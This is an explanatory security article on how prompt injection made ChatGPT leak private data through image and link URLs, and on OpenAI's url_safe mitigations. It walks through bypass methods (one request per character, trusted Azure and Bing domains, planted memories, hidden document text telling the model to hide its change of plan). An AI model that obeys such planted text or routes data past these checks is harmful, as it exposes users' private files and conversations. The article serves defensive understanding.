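# Zero-click data exfiltration from ChatGPT connectors and Deep Research, and OpenAI's URL-safety mitigations

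## How can a chatbot leak private data when nobody clicks anything?

Data exfiltration means moving private data to someone who should not have it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, it usually starts when an attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email. ChatGPT reads that text while doing an ordinary task for a user, follows the instructions, and puts some of the user's data into a web address that software then fetches automatically. The attacker can read whatever arrives at that address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak of this kind to OpenAI in early 2023. Researchers were still finding new variants in 2026.

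### Instructions and data in one stream

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the software around the model joins OpenAI's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's text into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), the same attention mechanism (which lets each token draw on the others) processes every token, with no built-in distinction between instructions to follow and text to read.

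Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them, as he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Developers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it could never treat the text as a command. The name may wrongly suggest that prompt injection can be fixed the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce, and that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix.

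In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the model will read on somebody else's behalf, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They also foresaw attacks in which an assistant reading a user's email finds instructions to send out personal data and follows them.

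Developers use special tags to mark which text in the sequence comes from the user and which comes from a tool such as a web browser, and they train the model to follow the user's instructions and treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Only the tag varied, so the classifier had nothing else to learn from. Then they placed messages that real users had typed inside the tag for tool output. The way the messages sounded outweighed their actual tag, and the classifier still gave a 76 to 88 per cent probability, depending on the model, that the user tag surrounded them.

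The same measure also predicted whether an agent (a model that acts through tools) would send out a secret file. In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command fixed and varied the words around it. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the classifier rated the command least user-like, and 70 per cent when it rated it most user-like. They probed only four openly available models of moderate size, so these figures do not carry over directly to the models behind ChatGPT. A separate test in the same paper better shows what training achieves. A plain planted command got the file out of most models 0 to 2 per cent of the time, but adding forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent.

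Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the difficulty into a theorem. Imagine an ideal detector that looks at the model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can reach is

½ × (1 − TV)

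where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). At a distance of 0.98 even the ideal detector is wrong once in a hundred times, and the error vanishes only at exactly 1. For single tokens some overlap is certain, because instructions and documents use the same words. For the representations deeper in the network, which context has reshaped, the paper assumes overlap instead of proving it. So the theorem rules out a guarantee for models of this design, but it cannot say how often a well-trained one will fail.

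That rate may be falling considerably. In August 2026, Willison discussed a test of Anthropic's recent Claude models that the company had commissioned from an outside firm. All 720 injection attempts against the models in Anthropic's coding tool failed. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack through a malicious software package that the tool's safeguards would probably miss.

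### How a web address carries data

Suppose a website keeps a picture of a cat at the made-up address `pictures.example/cat.png`. A browser that loads this address sends a request, and the server returns the cat. Now suppose the browser loads `pictures.example/cat.png?name=Maria` instead. The server can ignore everything after the question mark and return the same cat. But servers commonly keep a log of the addresses that visitors request, and this one now contains a line like:

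`09:14:02 GET /cat.png?name=Maria`

Whoever runs the server now knows Maria's name without having broken into anything, and the picture looks the same as always. The same method could leak an email address or a password.

Software often requests web addresses without anyone clicking. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives loading an embedded image and previewing a link as examples, and points out that the user may never notice. In ChatGPT, the simplest route for a leak is an image written in Markdown, a plain notation for formatting text. One line of Markdown can make the chat window show the picture at a given address, which the window fetches as soon as it displays the reply. A model can therefore send out Maria's name just by writing such a line with her name in the address.

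### What a leak needs, and how ChatGPT came to have it

A model that obeys an attacker's instructions can leak private data only if it has all three elements of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant that reads hostile web pages but cannot send data out may give its user a false summary, but it cannot leak the user's data.

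OpenAI created these conditions by adding useful features one at a time. Memory lets ChatGPT store details about a user and draw on them in later conversations. It is on by default, according to *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware. Browsing lets ChatGPT read pages that anyone can write. It also provides a way to send data out, because ChatGPT makes a request to somebody's server every time it opens a page. Deep Research, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing deep research* (February 2025), browses unattended, reading websites and documents for perhaps half an hour before delivering a report.

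Connectors, which let ChatGPT read a user's accounts in other services, gave it access to the most sensitive material. OpenAI's release note of 4 June 2025, preserved in devicebase's *Connectors in beta for deep research* (2025), lists services that Deep Research could combine with web sources, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint, Dropbox, GitHub and Teams. Connectors were available to business and education customers everywhere, and to Plus and Pro subscribers outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI then extended the Google connectors to ordinary chats, where ChatGPT can consult relevant emails and events without the user selecting them, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Integrates Gmail, Google Calendar & Google Contacts Into ChatGPT*.

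A mailbox meets two of the conditions because it holds private correspondence and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. Shared folders and calendars that accept invitations from strangers have the same weakness. A user who connected Gmail to Deep Research and left web search on had met all three conditions, probably without thinking of it as a security decision.

### Who can see it happen

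Who can notice a leak depends on which machine sends the request that carries the data. In a client-side leak, the user's own browser or app sends it, typically to fetch a Markdown image. An employer that monitors its staff's web traffic can see the request and perhaps block it, and an attentive user may notice an odd image in the reply.

In a service-side leak, OpenAI's servers make the request, such as when Deep Research opens a page. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory on a leak of Gmail data through Deep Research, stresses that the affected organisation has no traces to examine, because neither the data nor the attacker's address passes through its network. The chat window shows nothing unusual either, so only OpenAI, which runs the servers, and the attacker, who receives the data, can see the leak.

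Radware sells security products and has reason to stress the danger, but it is right that a company's web filter cannot inspect a connection between two outside parties. In a client-side attack, the filter can see the traffic but may still miss the leak. EchoLeak, an earlier attack by the security firm Aim Labs that is mentioned in Radware's advisory, sent data through a Microsoft Teams address that corporate filters trusted, so the traffic looked harmless.

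### What "zero-click" means

Researchers call most of these attacks "zero-click", but they use the term differently. Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, the overview page for a set of attacks that the security company presented in 2025, defines it as no user interaction. Yet in the ChatGPT attack that Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post describes in detail, the victim uploads a poisoned document and asks for a summary, but doesn't click on anything afterwards. The Decoder reported a variant closer to the "no user interaction" definition, in which the attacker shares the document to the victim's Google Drive and a harmless request about a recent meeting triggers the attack.

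Radware defines "zero-click" differently. In its ShadowLeak advisory, the term means that the victim doesn't need to click or open a malicious link. The victim still has to act, since in Radware's *ShadowLeak* research post an employee asks Deep Research for a report on the day's emails. In its later work on ZombieAgent, Radware calls the version that arrives by email "zero-click" and the version with a shared file "one-click", because the victim has to give the file to ChatGPT. By that definition, Zenity's upload attack would also be one-click.

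From here on, "zero-click" has a looser meaning: the victim clicks no malicious link, but may have to ask ChatGPT for something ordinary, such as a summary. This covers the upload attacks as well as the email ones. An upload attack works only if someone chooses to open the poisoned file with ChatGPT, which a careful user might decline to do. To send a poisoned email, an attacker needs only the victim's address, and the attack then runs when the user makes a request they would have made anyway. Staff training does little to prevent this, because the user sees nothing suspicious that would make them stop.

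### Resisting the instruction or closing the way out

A defender can try to stop the model from obeying planted text. Model-level defences include training the model to rank the user's instructions above anything it reads, marking outside text as data, and running a filter that looks for injections before the model sees them. These defences make attacks harder, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are not a hard security boundary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that filters usually miss well-developed attacks because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

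An output-channel defence controls where data can go, whether or not the model obeys malicious instructions. Ordinary software outside the model checks each address before anything loads. For example, under a rule OpenAI published in January 2026, an agent may automatically fetch only exact addresses that an independent crawler has already seen on the public web. The theorem of Pant and colleagues does not cover such checks, because it exempts systems where a mechanism outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. David C likewise advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

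OpenAI uses both safety training and an address check. It says most of the attempts it knows of to steal data from ChatGPT conversations fail because safety training makes the model refuse, and the address check covers cases in which the model complies. Willison observes that vendors across the industry have usually responded to a reported leak by closing the particular route the data took. That route is often the easiest of the three conditions to remove, since an assistant that can read neither private files nor outside text is much less useful.

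Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's rule doesn't prevent the injection itself, so planted text can still distort an answer after the route for leaking data is closed. Closing the route also makes the chatbot less convenient to use. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because strict rules produce frequent warnings, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

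## What was the 2023 image leak, and what did url_safe do about it?

The leak that led OpenAI to start checking web addresses used Markdown images. Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found it at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later, according to Rehberger's post *ChatGPT Plugins*. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. OpenAI eventually replied that showing images was a feature and that it planned no changes. It introduced a check called url_safe in December 2023 and, as Embrace The Red recounts, tightened it around August 2025. The attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2023 and 2024 therefore don't show how ChatGPT behaves now.

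### From copied text to an image request

Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack in which a script on the attacker's web page added an instruction to any text a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT without rereading it, the instruction became part of their message. The instruction was to add a Markdown image from the attacker's server to ChatGPT's reply and write some of the conversation into the image's address. When the visitor's browser fetched the image, it sent that data to the attacker. The image was a single transparent pixel, so the reply looked normal.

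The instruction could also tell ChatGPT to add such an image to every later reply in the same chat. In Samoilenko's demonstration, each question the user then asked reached the server as an image request. Another test sent out code that ChatGPT had just corrected, including the username and password written into it.

Samoilenko warned that the attack was harder than it sounded. ChatGPT's replies vary randomly, so an instruction that worked once might fail the next time, and the topic of the conversation also affected the result. It was easy to make ChatGPT send the user's last message, but very difficult to make it pick out passwords or API keys (the codes that programs use to log in to services). When ChatGPT was slow, the user might also see something odd as the reply appeared. Samoilenko still thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from including any Markdown images in its replies.

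### How new features widened the leak

Plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services, made the copying and pasting unnecessary. If a plugin fetched a web page containing an attacker's instructions, ChatGPT might summarise the whole conversation and put the summary into an image address. Rehberger demonstrated this with WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites, and recovered a password-like phrase the user had typed earlier in the chat. SecurityWeek reported in December 2023 that asking ChatGPT to summarise a hostile website was enough to trigger the leak.

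Some plugins could also reach data outside the chat. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes a demonstration by Rehberger in which a web page made ChatGPT fetch recent Gmail messages through Zapier, a plugin that connects to other services. ChatGPT then sent the data out by asking WebPilot to open a URL containing it. This attack used no image, so a fix for images alone would not have stopped it.

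*A New Era in LLM Security* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most browsers and servers accept addresses of up to about 2,000 characters, which limits how much data an image address can carry. In September 2023, Rehberger found a way round this limit, which he described in Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. The planted text instructed ChatGPT to save the conversation through any available plugin, as a document, a diagram or a video with subtitles. The plugin stored the result online and returned a link. The image address then had to carry only that link, which the attacker could open to read the entire conversation.

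Custom instructions, which are standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every conversation, made the leak last longer. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Rehberger showed that an attacker who changed them would receive a summary of every exchange. He compared this to breaking into a mailbox and setting up a forwarding rule before leaving. *From ChatBot To SpyBot*, by the security company Imperva, later described one way an attacker might get the access needed to change the instructions. Because of flaws in ChatGPT's website, an access token could be stolen. The token worked for about two and a half days, but the altered instructions would keep working after it expired.

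In November 2023 OpenAI announced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. The builder writes the instructions, so a malicious builder doesn't need prompt injection. In Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, Rehberger presented a GPT that offered to play tic-tac-toe but first asked for the user's email address and password, then sent both to an outside server through a hidden image. OpenAI's automatic review rejected the first version, which contained words such as "steal" and "malicious", but accepted one that Rehberger had reworded. OpenAI closed his report as "Not Applicable".

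Each of these features made a fix more urgent and harder to make. Rehberger pointed out that a growing number of plugins relied on ChatGPT displaying images from other sites. Blocking those images in April would have caused little disruption, but by the time custom instructions arrived, doing so would have broken other developers' products.

### Microsoft's block on outside images

Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, and Rehberger reported it a day before he wrote to OpenAI. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how a comment or advertisement on a web page could send out other information from that page along with a summary of the chat. Microsoft told him on 15 June 2023 that it had fixed the problem. When he retested, the attack failed, and he found that Bing Chat now had a content security policy.

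A content security policy, which a website sends to the browser with the page, lists the places from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from four Microsoft domains. Planted text could still make the chatbot write the address of an image on the attacker's server, but the browser would not request that image, however cleverly the attacker had disguised the data.

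Microsoft (2025) calls this kind of measure deterministic because it guarantees that a particular attack will fail even if the model obeys the attacker. Training and filters are probabilistic, because they only make an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft prefers deterministic measures where it can find them, and says it followed up on Rehberger's report by blocking related routes, including certain untrusted links.

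The flaw was common across the industry. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) lists eleven products in which Rehberger found and reported it, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub's coding assistant. By the time he published the tic-tac-toe demonstration in December 2023, the makers of Bing Chat, Bard and Claude had fixed it.

### How url_safe worked

Later that month, OpenAI changed how the ChatGPT website handled images. Rehberger noticed the change the day after he gave a live demonstration in which his server received details of a volunteer's conversation. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes what he could work out about it.

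Before displaying an image, the web app now sent the image's URL to an OpenAI service called url_safe, and requested the image only if the service marked the URL safe. Rehberger tried a URL on his own server with an email address added to the end. The service marked it unsafe, and the browser never contacted his server.

The url_safe check ran on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI did not publish its criteria, whereas anyone can read a content security policy in their browser. Rehberger wondered whether url_safe looked addresses up in Microsoft's Bing index. He saw some advantages in a central service, since OpenAI could look for attacks in the record of addresses the app submitted and might eventually let business customers set stricter rules.

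Willison (2023), in a post with the same title, was less impressed. He called the fix "a half-baked solution" and wondered why OpenAI had not just blocked images from other sites. He expected attackers to get past it by hiding data in file names or subdomains (the part of an address before a site's main name, such as `maria` in `maria.pictures.example`).

The check also worked only if the ChatGPT app called url_safe before loading an image, and the iPhone app did not do this in December 2023. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had left this step to the apps for speed, because ChatGPT displays a reply while the model is still writing it. A check on OpenAI's servers would have protected every app at once.

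### What outsiders worked out about the criteria

In his first test, Rehberger put images on his server at 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them passed the `url_safe` check. The address ending in `a.png` passed but the one ending in `d.png` failed, although they differed only in that letter.

Wu and colleagues tested the check more systematically. They found that the model refused when a user directly asked it to print a link to an outside image. It complied when they hid the request in a word puzzle or put it on a web page, so the refusal gave little protection. The url_safe check allowed a fixed image address that a prompt or web page already contained, but blocked an address if ChatGPT had inserted a secret into it. Wu and colleagues concluded that url_safe allowed any address that had already appeared in the conversation.

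Such a rule is sensible because an address that is complete before the model adds anything to it should not contain the user's private data. But Wu and colleagues found a way to put an address containing private data into the conversation before ChatGPT displayed it. Their planted text told ChatGPT to build the address, save it in a document through a plugin, and then read the document back. This made the address part of the conversation, so url_safe accepted it. The attack worked with all eight web-reading plugins they tried. OpenAI has since withdrawn plugins, so this version of the attack no longer works.

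Imperva questioned the service directly and found something close to a plain text search. An address passed if it matched any part of what the user had supplied, including the custom instructions. It did not even have to be a valid address. There were also exceptions for addresses that had never appeared:

- A bare domain such as `example.com` passed, but a subdomain of it did not. Imperva's explanation is that an attacker can invent subdomains freely to carry data, whereas every new domain costs money.
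- Any subdomain of google.com passed.
- On openai.com, any subdomain passed, and so did any page or added data.

The last two exceptions worried Imperva because large sites often have addresses that forward the browser to another site. If an attacker found one on a trusted domain, a request that url_safe had approved could end up on the attacker's server.

*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, gives a similar list of factors that seemed to affect url_safe's result: the domain, the subdomain, any added parameters (the data after a question mark) and the content of the conversation. By then the service checked most links as well as images, and ChatGPT left out the ones that failed. Tenable and Imperva broadly agree, but both inferred the rules from outside, and OpenAI could change them at any time. A search for earlier text would not by itself explain why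 Rehberger's `a` passed and his `d` failed, so the 2023 version may have worked differently.

### Sending data one character at a time

Even a perfect test of whether an address contains private data can miss a leak. Suppose an attacker owns 36 fixed addresses, `pictures.example/a` to `pictures.example/z` and `pictures.example/0` to `pictures.example/9`, and lists them all in the planted text. To send the word "hi", ChatGPT displays the image at the address for `h` and then the one for `i`. Neither address contains anything private, and both were in the conversation from the start. The attacker reads the word from the order of the requests.

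This is one-address-per-character encoding. With a choice of *N* addresses and *k* requests in a known order, an attacker can distinguish

*N*^*k*

different messages. Six requests to ten addresses are enough for any six-digit login code, since 10⁶ is a million. Ten requests to 36 addresses can carry any ten-character password made of lowercase letters and digits. A 2,000-character email, however, would take about 2,000 requests, where the original leak could send a summary of it in one.

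Rehberger used the method to send "hi" on the day he discovered url_safe. Embrace The Red also notes two practical weaknesses. The requests may arrive out of order, and because browsers cache images, the second `l` in "hello" may not produce a request. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI limit each reply to one image, or a handful at most, which would have made the method much slower.

Imperva found two variations that exploited the rules it had uncovered. One used a single long address containing every character in turn. ChatGPT cut the address off after the character being sent, and url_safe accepted the shortened version because it matched part of a longer text in the conversation. The other used a separate domain for each character. url_safe accepted bare domains even if they hadn't appeared before, so the planted text needed only the naming pattern. At $1 to $2 per domain, a full set of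 letters and digits would cost $36 to $72.

*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) showed that the same idea worked without images. It used ChatGPT's browsing tool, which would open an address only if it was written out in the prompt. The first attack hid instructions in a long block of code for the victim to paste into ChatGPT. The instructions listed one address for each age group and told ChatGPT to open the one that fitted the user. ChatGPT could guess the user's age from a remark about finishing high school or retiring in five years.

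A second attack sent multi-digit numbers, such as a postal code. It supplied a separate address for each position in the number, and ChatGPT indicated the digit by how many characters of the address's ending it included: one for 0, two for 1, and so on. ChatGPT would not open the same address twice, so using separate addresses allowed the attack to send repeated digits. The model tended to make mistakes when it worked out the lengths itself, so Schwartzman had it run a short program to calculate them.

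The browsing tool opened no more than ten addresses per prompt, so this attack could steal at most ten characters at a time. That would have slowed the theft of a long document considerably, but ten characters are enough for a postal code, phone number or short password. Schwartzman does not report a similar limit for images. OpenAI judged the report not applicable.

After the original leak, url_safe made large thefts harder. Imperva, which had found three ways past it, still thought an attacker would struggle to take large amounts of data unnoticed. Short secrets, which include some of the data people most need to protect, remained exposed.

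### SpAIware: an app without the check

The macOS app that OpenAI released in 2024 never contacted url_safe, and neither did the iPhone and Android apps, so an attacker targeting their users did not need to spell anything out. ChatGPT also had its memory feature by then, and Rehberger exploited memory and the missing check together in a macOS attack he called SpAIware.

The victim asked ChatGPT to read a hostile website or document. Text in that source made ChatGPT save a memory with instructions to add an invisible image to every future reply and write the latest messages into the image's address. ChatGPT consulted its memories in every new conversation, so after a single exposure, the attacker kept receiving both the victim's messages and ChatGPT's replies, even after the victim closed the original chat.

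Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how OpenAI handled the two halves of the attack. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. In June he sent a demonstration of the full attack, and in September OpenAI fixed the image leak in the macOS app. The fix did not stop websites from planting memories. Any malicious memory already planted would remain after the update, but the app would no longer send data out through images.

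Rehberger later showed at the Black Hat Europe security conference that a planted memory could make ChatGPT keep checking a server for new instructions. An attacker could then change what a victim's ChatGPT did long after the first infection, much as criminals control networks of hijacked computers.

### Checking each address or blocking outside images

A block like Microsoft's would have been the better first step against the 2023 image leak. Because the browser would not have contacted the attacker's server, the block would have stopped both the original leak and the variant that gives each character its own image address. It would also have had no hidden criteria for outsiders to probe. *Trust No AI* recommends content security policies for this purpose.

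A block would have stopped ChatGPT from showing pictures from around the web, a useful feature in a product that searches it. When OpenAI published its newer rule in January 2026, it explained why it preferred to check individual addresses. It said that a list of approved sites can lead to frequent warnings, and can give false security because a trusted site may forward visitors to an untrusted one. The objection about warnings is stronger for links and browsing than for images, because a blocked image can fail to appear without the user having to decide anything.

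Microsoft's own experience supports treating forwarding as a serious risk. Its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, also had a content security policy, but with a long list of approved domains. Willison (2025) explained that the Teams address used in EchoLeak was on an approved domain and forwarded requests to other servers. Bing Chat approved only four domains, so an attacker had far fewer places to look for such an address. OpenAI's check had the same weakness because it exempted whole domains, and researchers later got data past it through trusted Azure and Bing addresses.

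A content security policy also covers only what the user's browser loads. It could not have stopped Schwartzman's attack, in which ChatGPT's browsing tool opened the addresses, and OpenAI would have had to build an equivalent block into its phone and desktop apps. A browsing tool limited to a few approved sites is not much use, so it was hard to avoid judging individual addresses for browsing. But OpenAI could have done that and also blocked outside images.

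Loading an outside image also reveals information about the user, even when the image's address contains no private data. In May 2026 the security company Permiso reported in *ChatGPhish* that ChatGPT's website still loaded some fixed outside images from a page the user had asked it to summarise. Permiso said the image's owner could see the user's IP address (which identifies their internet connection), browser type and the time of ChatGPT's reply. This could confirm that a particular person had read a particular page. OpenAI marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one.

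## How did AgentFlayer and others get data out through trusted domains?

In 2025, Rehberger and two security companies, Zenity and Tenable, published attacks that got private data out of ChatGPT through URLs on domains that url_safe trusted. Zenity's AgentFlayer and Rehberger's attack both sent data to storage space that anyone can rent from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Tenable used Bing links that redirected the browser to pages Tenable controlled. OpenAI closed the Azure route around August 2025, but Tenable also got its leak to work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month.

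### Why a trusted domain can leak data

A domain name shows which company runs a site, but not who controls each page or who can read the logs. On a cloud storage service, the customer often controls the pages and can read the logs. An Azure storage customer chooses an account name, and their files appear at addresses beginning `accountname.blob.core.windows.net`. Microsoft owns the domain and runs the servers, but the customer decides what to store and can log every request. A check that accepts all of windows.net therefore accepts addresses belonging to anyone with an Azure account, including an attacker.

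The other weakness, which worried Imperva, is that an address on a trusted domain may forward the browser to the attacker's server. Many sites use such redirects, for example to count how many people follow a link.

Not every trusted domain is useful to an attacker. Rehberger sets out three conditions in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, which describes the remote-control attack he presented at Black Hat Europe:

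- url_safe must accept the site.
- The site must accept data in a GET request, the ordinary kind that a browser makes for a page or an image.
- The attacker must be able to see the data that arrives, for example in a log.

GitHub met only the first two. Rehberger's planted memory made ChatGPT collect new instructions from public GitHub threads he had written. ChatGPT could also have sent private data to GitHub, but only Microsoft, which owns the site, can read its server logs, so Rehberger needed another domain to get data out. He found several, and Azure storage was the easiest to demonstrate. He reported his findings to OpenAI in early October 2024.

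### A poisoned document and a search of Google Drive

Zenity Labs (2025) announced AgentFlayer on 6 August 2025 at Black Hat USA, a security conference. Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented it there. The name covers attacks on AI assistants from several companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce. The attack on ChatGPT stole API keys from a victim's Google Drive.

The AgentFlayer attack hid text in an ordinary-looking document, using a tiny white font that a person would not notice on a white page. The victim, who had connected Google Drive to ChatGPT, uploaded the document and asked for a summary. The hidden text was written to look like the end of the document followed by a new message from the user. In that message, the supposed user withdrew the request for a summary and claimed to be a developer on a deadline who urgently needed some API keys stored in Drive. The supposed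 user then told ChatGPT to find the keys, write them into the address of an image, and not mention the change of plan.

Zenity Labs included the story because ChatGPT is reluctant to handle this kind of sensitive information. The story's success fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the source of a message largely by how it sounds.

Zenity's first attempt failed at the last step. The hidden text took effect, but the image address pointed to a server on Beeceptor, a service developers use for testing, and the url_safe check rejected it. ChatGPT did not display the image, so the keys did not leak.

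For the second attempt, Zenity stored a harmless picture on Azure, turned on request logging, and had ChatGPT add the keys to the end of the picture's address. This time url_safe accepted the address, and the victim's browser fetched the picture. Azure recorded the full address, including the keys, in a log that Zenity could read.

Wu and colleagues had found in 2024 that url_safe blocked an address if ChatGPT had inserted a secret into it. Trust in the domain evidently overrode that check for addresses on Azure. The request would also have looked normal to an employer monitoring its network, since many companies use Azure storage.

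The victim received a picture instead of the summary, which might have made them suspicious, but the attacker already had the keys by the time the picture appeared.

Zenity showed that the attack could work but did not report how often it succeeded. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* adds that the attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. That limit does little to protect API keys, which are short enough to fit in one URL and may give access to a company's other systems.

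### What connectors added to the 2023 leak

AgentFlayer sent data out through an image URL, as the 2023 leak did, but the connector gave it access to much more data. The 2023 leak could take only what was already in the conversation, unless the user had added a plugin such as Zapier.

Connectors let an attacker use ChatGPT to search a user's files for secrets, including ones never mentioned in a chat. The attacker doesn't need to know which file contains a secret, or even whether it exists. In 2023, Samoilenko had found it very difficult to make ChatGPT pick out API keys from a conversation. Two years later, Zenity's hidden text described the data to find, and ChatGPT's file search found it.

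Zenity demonstrated the attack on Google Drive but argues that it would work with any service ChatGPT can read, including GitHub and SharePoint. Many of these services hold an employer's files, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT access to cloud-based documents and third-party research tools* (2025) presented the cloud storage connectors as features for business users. One employee who uploads a poisoned document could therefore expose information belonging to colleagues or customers.

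A connector can also bring the attacker's text into ChatGPT, as in the shared-document variant that The Decoder reported. An attacker needs only the victim's email address to share a file, which is probably what Zenity Labs means when it says an attacker could hijack a ChatGPT session with just an email address. Zenity also warns that a malicious employee could add hidden text to every document they can access and wait for colleagues to upload one.

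OpenAI made connectors more widely available within a week of Zenity's presentation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus subscribers could search Box, Dropbox, Notion, SharePoint, Teams and other services in ordinary chats starting on 11 August. The next day, OpenAI began extending the Google connectors to Pro subscribers' ordinary chats.

Deep Research users still had to select each connector for every request. In an ordinary chat, someone who had connected Gmail weeks earlier might not realise that a question would make ChatGPT read their mail.

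### Past conversations through the same Azure domain

According to Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, Rehberger published his own Azure attack on 1 August 2025, five days before Zenity's announcement. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how the attack worked without any connector.

By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations. Rehberger found that the system prompt, the text OpenAI places ahead of each conversation, included material from the user's recent conversations. It also contained their saved memories and other notes about them. All this was therefore already in the model's context when it read a hostile web page or PDF, and an attacker only had to plant text there asking for it. In the demonstration, ChatGPT copied the section on recent conversations into an image address on Azure, and Rehberger read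 it in his storage account's log.

Rehberger's new attack, unlike SpAIware, could expose conversations from before the victim encountered the attacker's text. Someone who asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page could have details stolen from an unrelated chat about their health or work. AgentFlayer could search more information, but Rehberger's attack also threatened people who had never connected another account to ChatGPT.

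Rehberger advised OpenAI to tighten url_safe, publish its list of trusted domains, and let business customers set their own. He named windows.net and apache.org as trusted domains where he could read the logs.

Keeping the list secret gave limited protection, because Rehberger, Imperva and others had already found many of the exceptions by trial and error. Publishing it would have saved attackers some work, but customers had no easy way to learn that ChatGPT trusted every storage account on Azure. Anyone who managed such an account could probably have seen the danger from the list. A redirect would have been harder to spot, because a domain name doesn't show where each of its addresses leads.

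### How Bing links forwarded data one letter at a time

Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* reports such a redirect on bing.com, a domain that url_safe always accepted. Bing's search results link to each website through a bing.com address that forwards the browser to the site. Anyone who gets a page into Bing's index therefore gets an address on a trusted domain that leads to that page.

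The redirect solved the problem Rehberger had with GitHub. Tenable could not read Bing's logs, but Bing redirected each request to a server whose logs Tenable could read.

Unlike Azure's links, Bing's break if changed, so ChatGPT could not add a user's data to the end of one. Tenable got round this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet, then using the 26 links to spell out the data one letter at a time.

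The Bing method was much slower than the Azure method. A 40-character API key could leave in one request to Azure but would take 40 through Bing. The attacker would also need extra pages for digits and, usually, for capital letters. A name or a short fact from the user's memories would take far fewer requests.

The same weakness helped with phishing, in which an attacker lures people to a fake or harmful site. Bing links also passed url_safe's check on clickable links, so planted text could make ChatGPT add one to the end of a summary. A user might trust the link because ChatGPT appeared to recommend it.

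### How the isolated browsing model passed on instructions

Tenable published the Bing bypass in March 2025 and in November included it among seven findings it called HackedGPT. The bypass alone could not have leaked anything from the web pages ChatGPT read, because OpenAI had separated browsing from the user's private data.

Tenable found that when ChatGPT opens a web page, it passes the job to a second model that identifies itself as SearchGPT. This model reads the page and reports back, but it has no access to the user's memories or the rest of the conversation. Tenable checked this with an account whose memories included a request for emojis in every reply, which ChatGPT followed but SearchGPT did not. SearchGPT readily followed instructions planted in web pages, but it had no private data to leak.

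ChatGPT sometimes passes SearchGPT's report to the user unchanged, and the report then becomes part of the conversation as one of ChatGPT's own messages. Tenable exploited this by planting text that made SearchGPT end its report with further instructions, addressed to ChatGPT, which had access to the user's memories when SearchGPT did not. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, found the instructions in what looked like its own earlier words, and followed them.

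Tenable calls this conversation injection. In a full attack, it worked like this:

1. The attacker leaves a comment containing instructions under a blog post.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to summarise the post.
3. SearchGPT reads the comment and adds instructions for ChatGPT to its summary.
4. The user replies with a follow-up question.
5. ChatGPT follows the instructions and spells out private data through images at Bing links.

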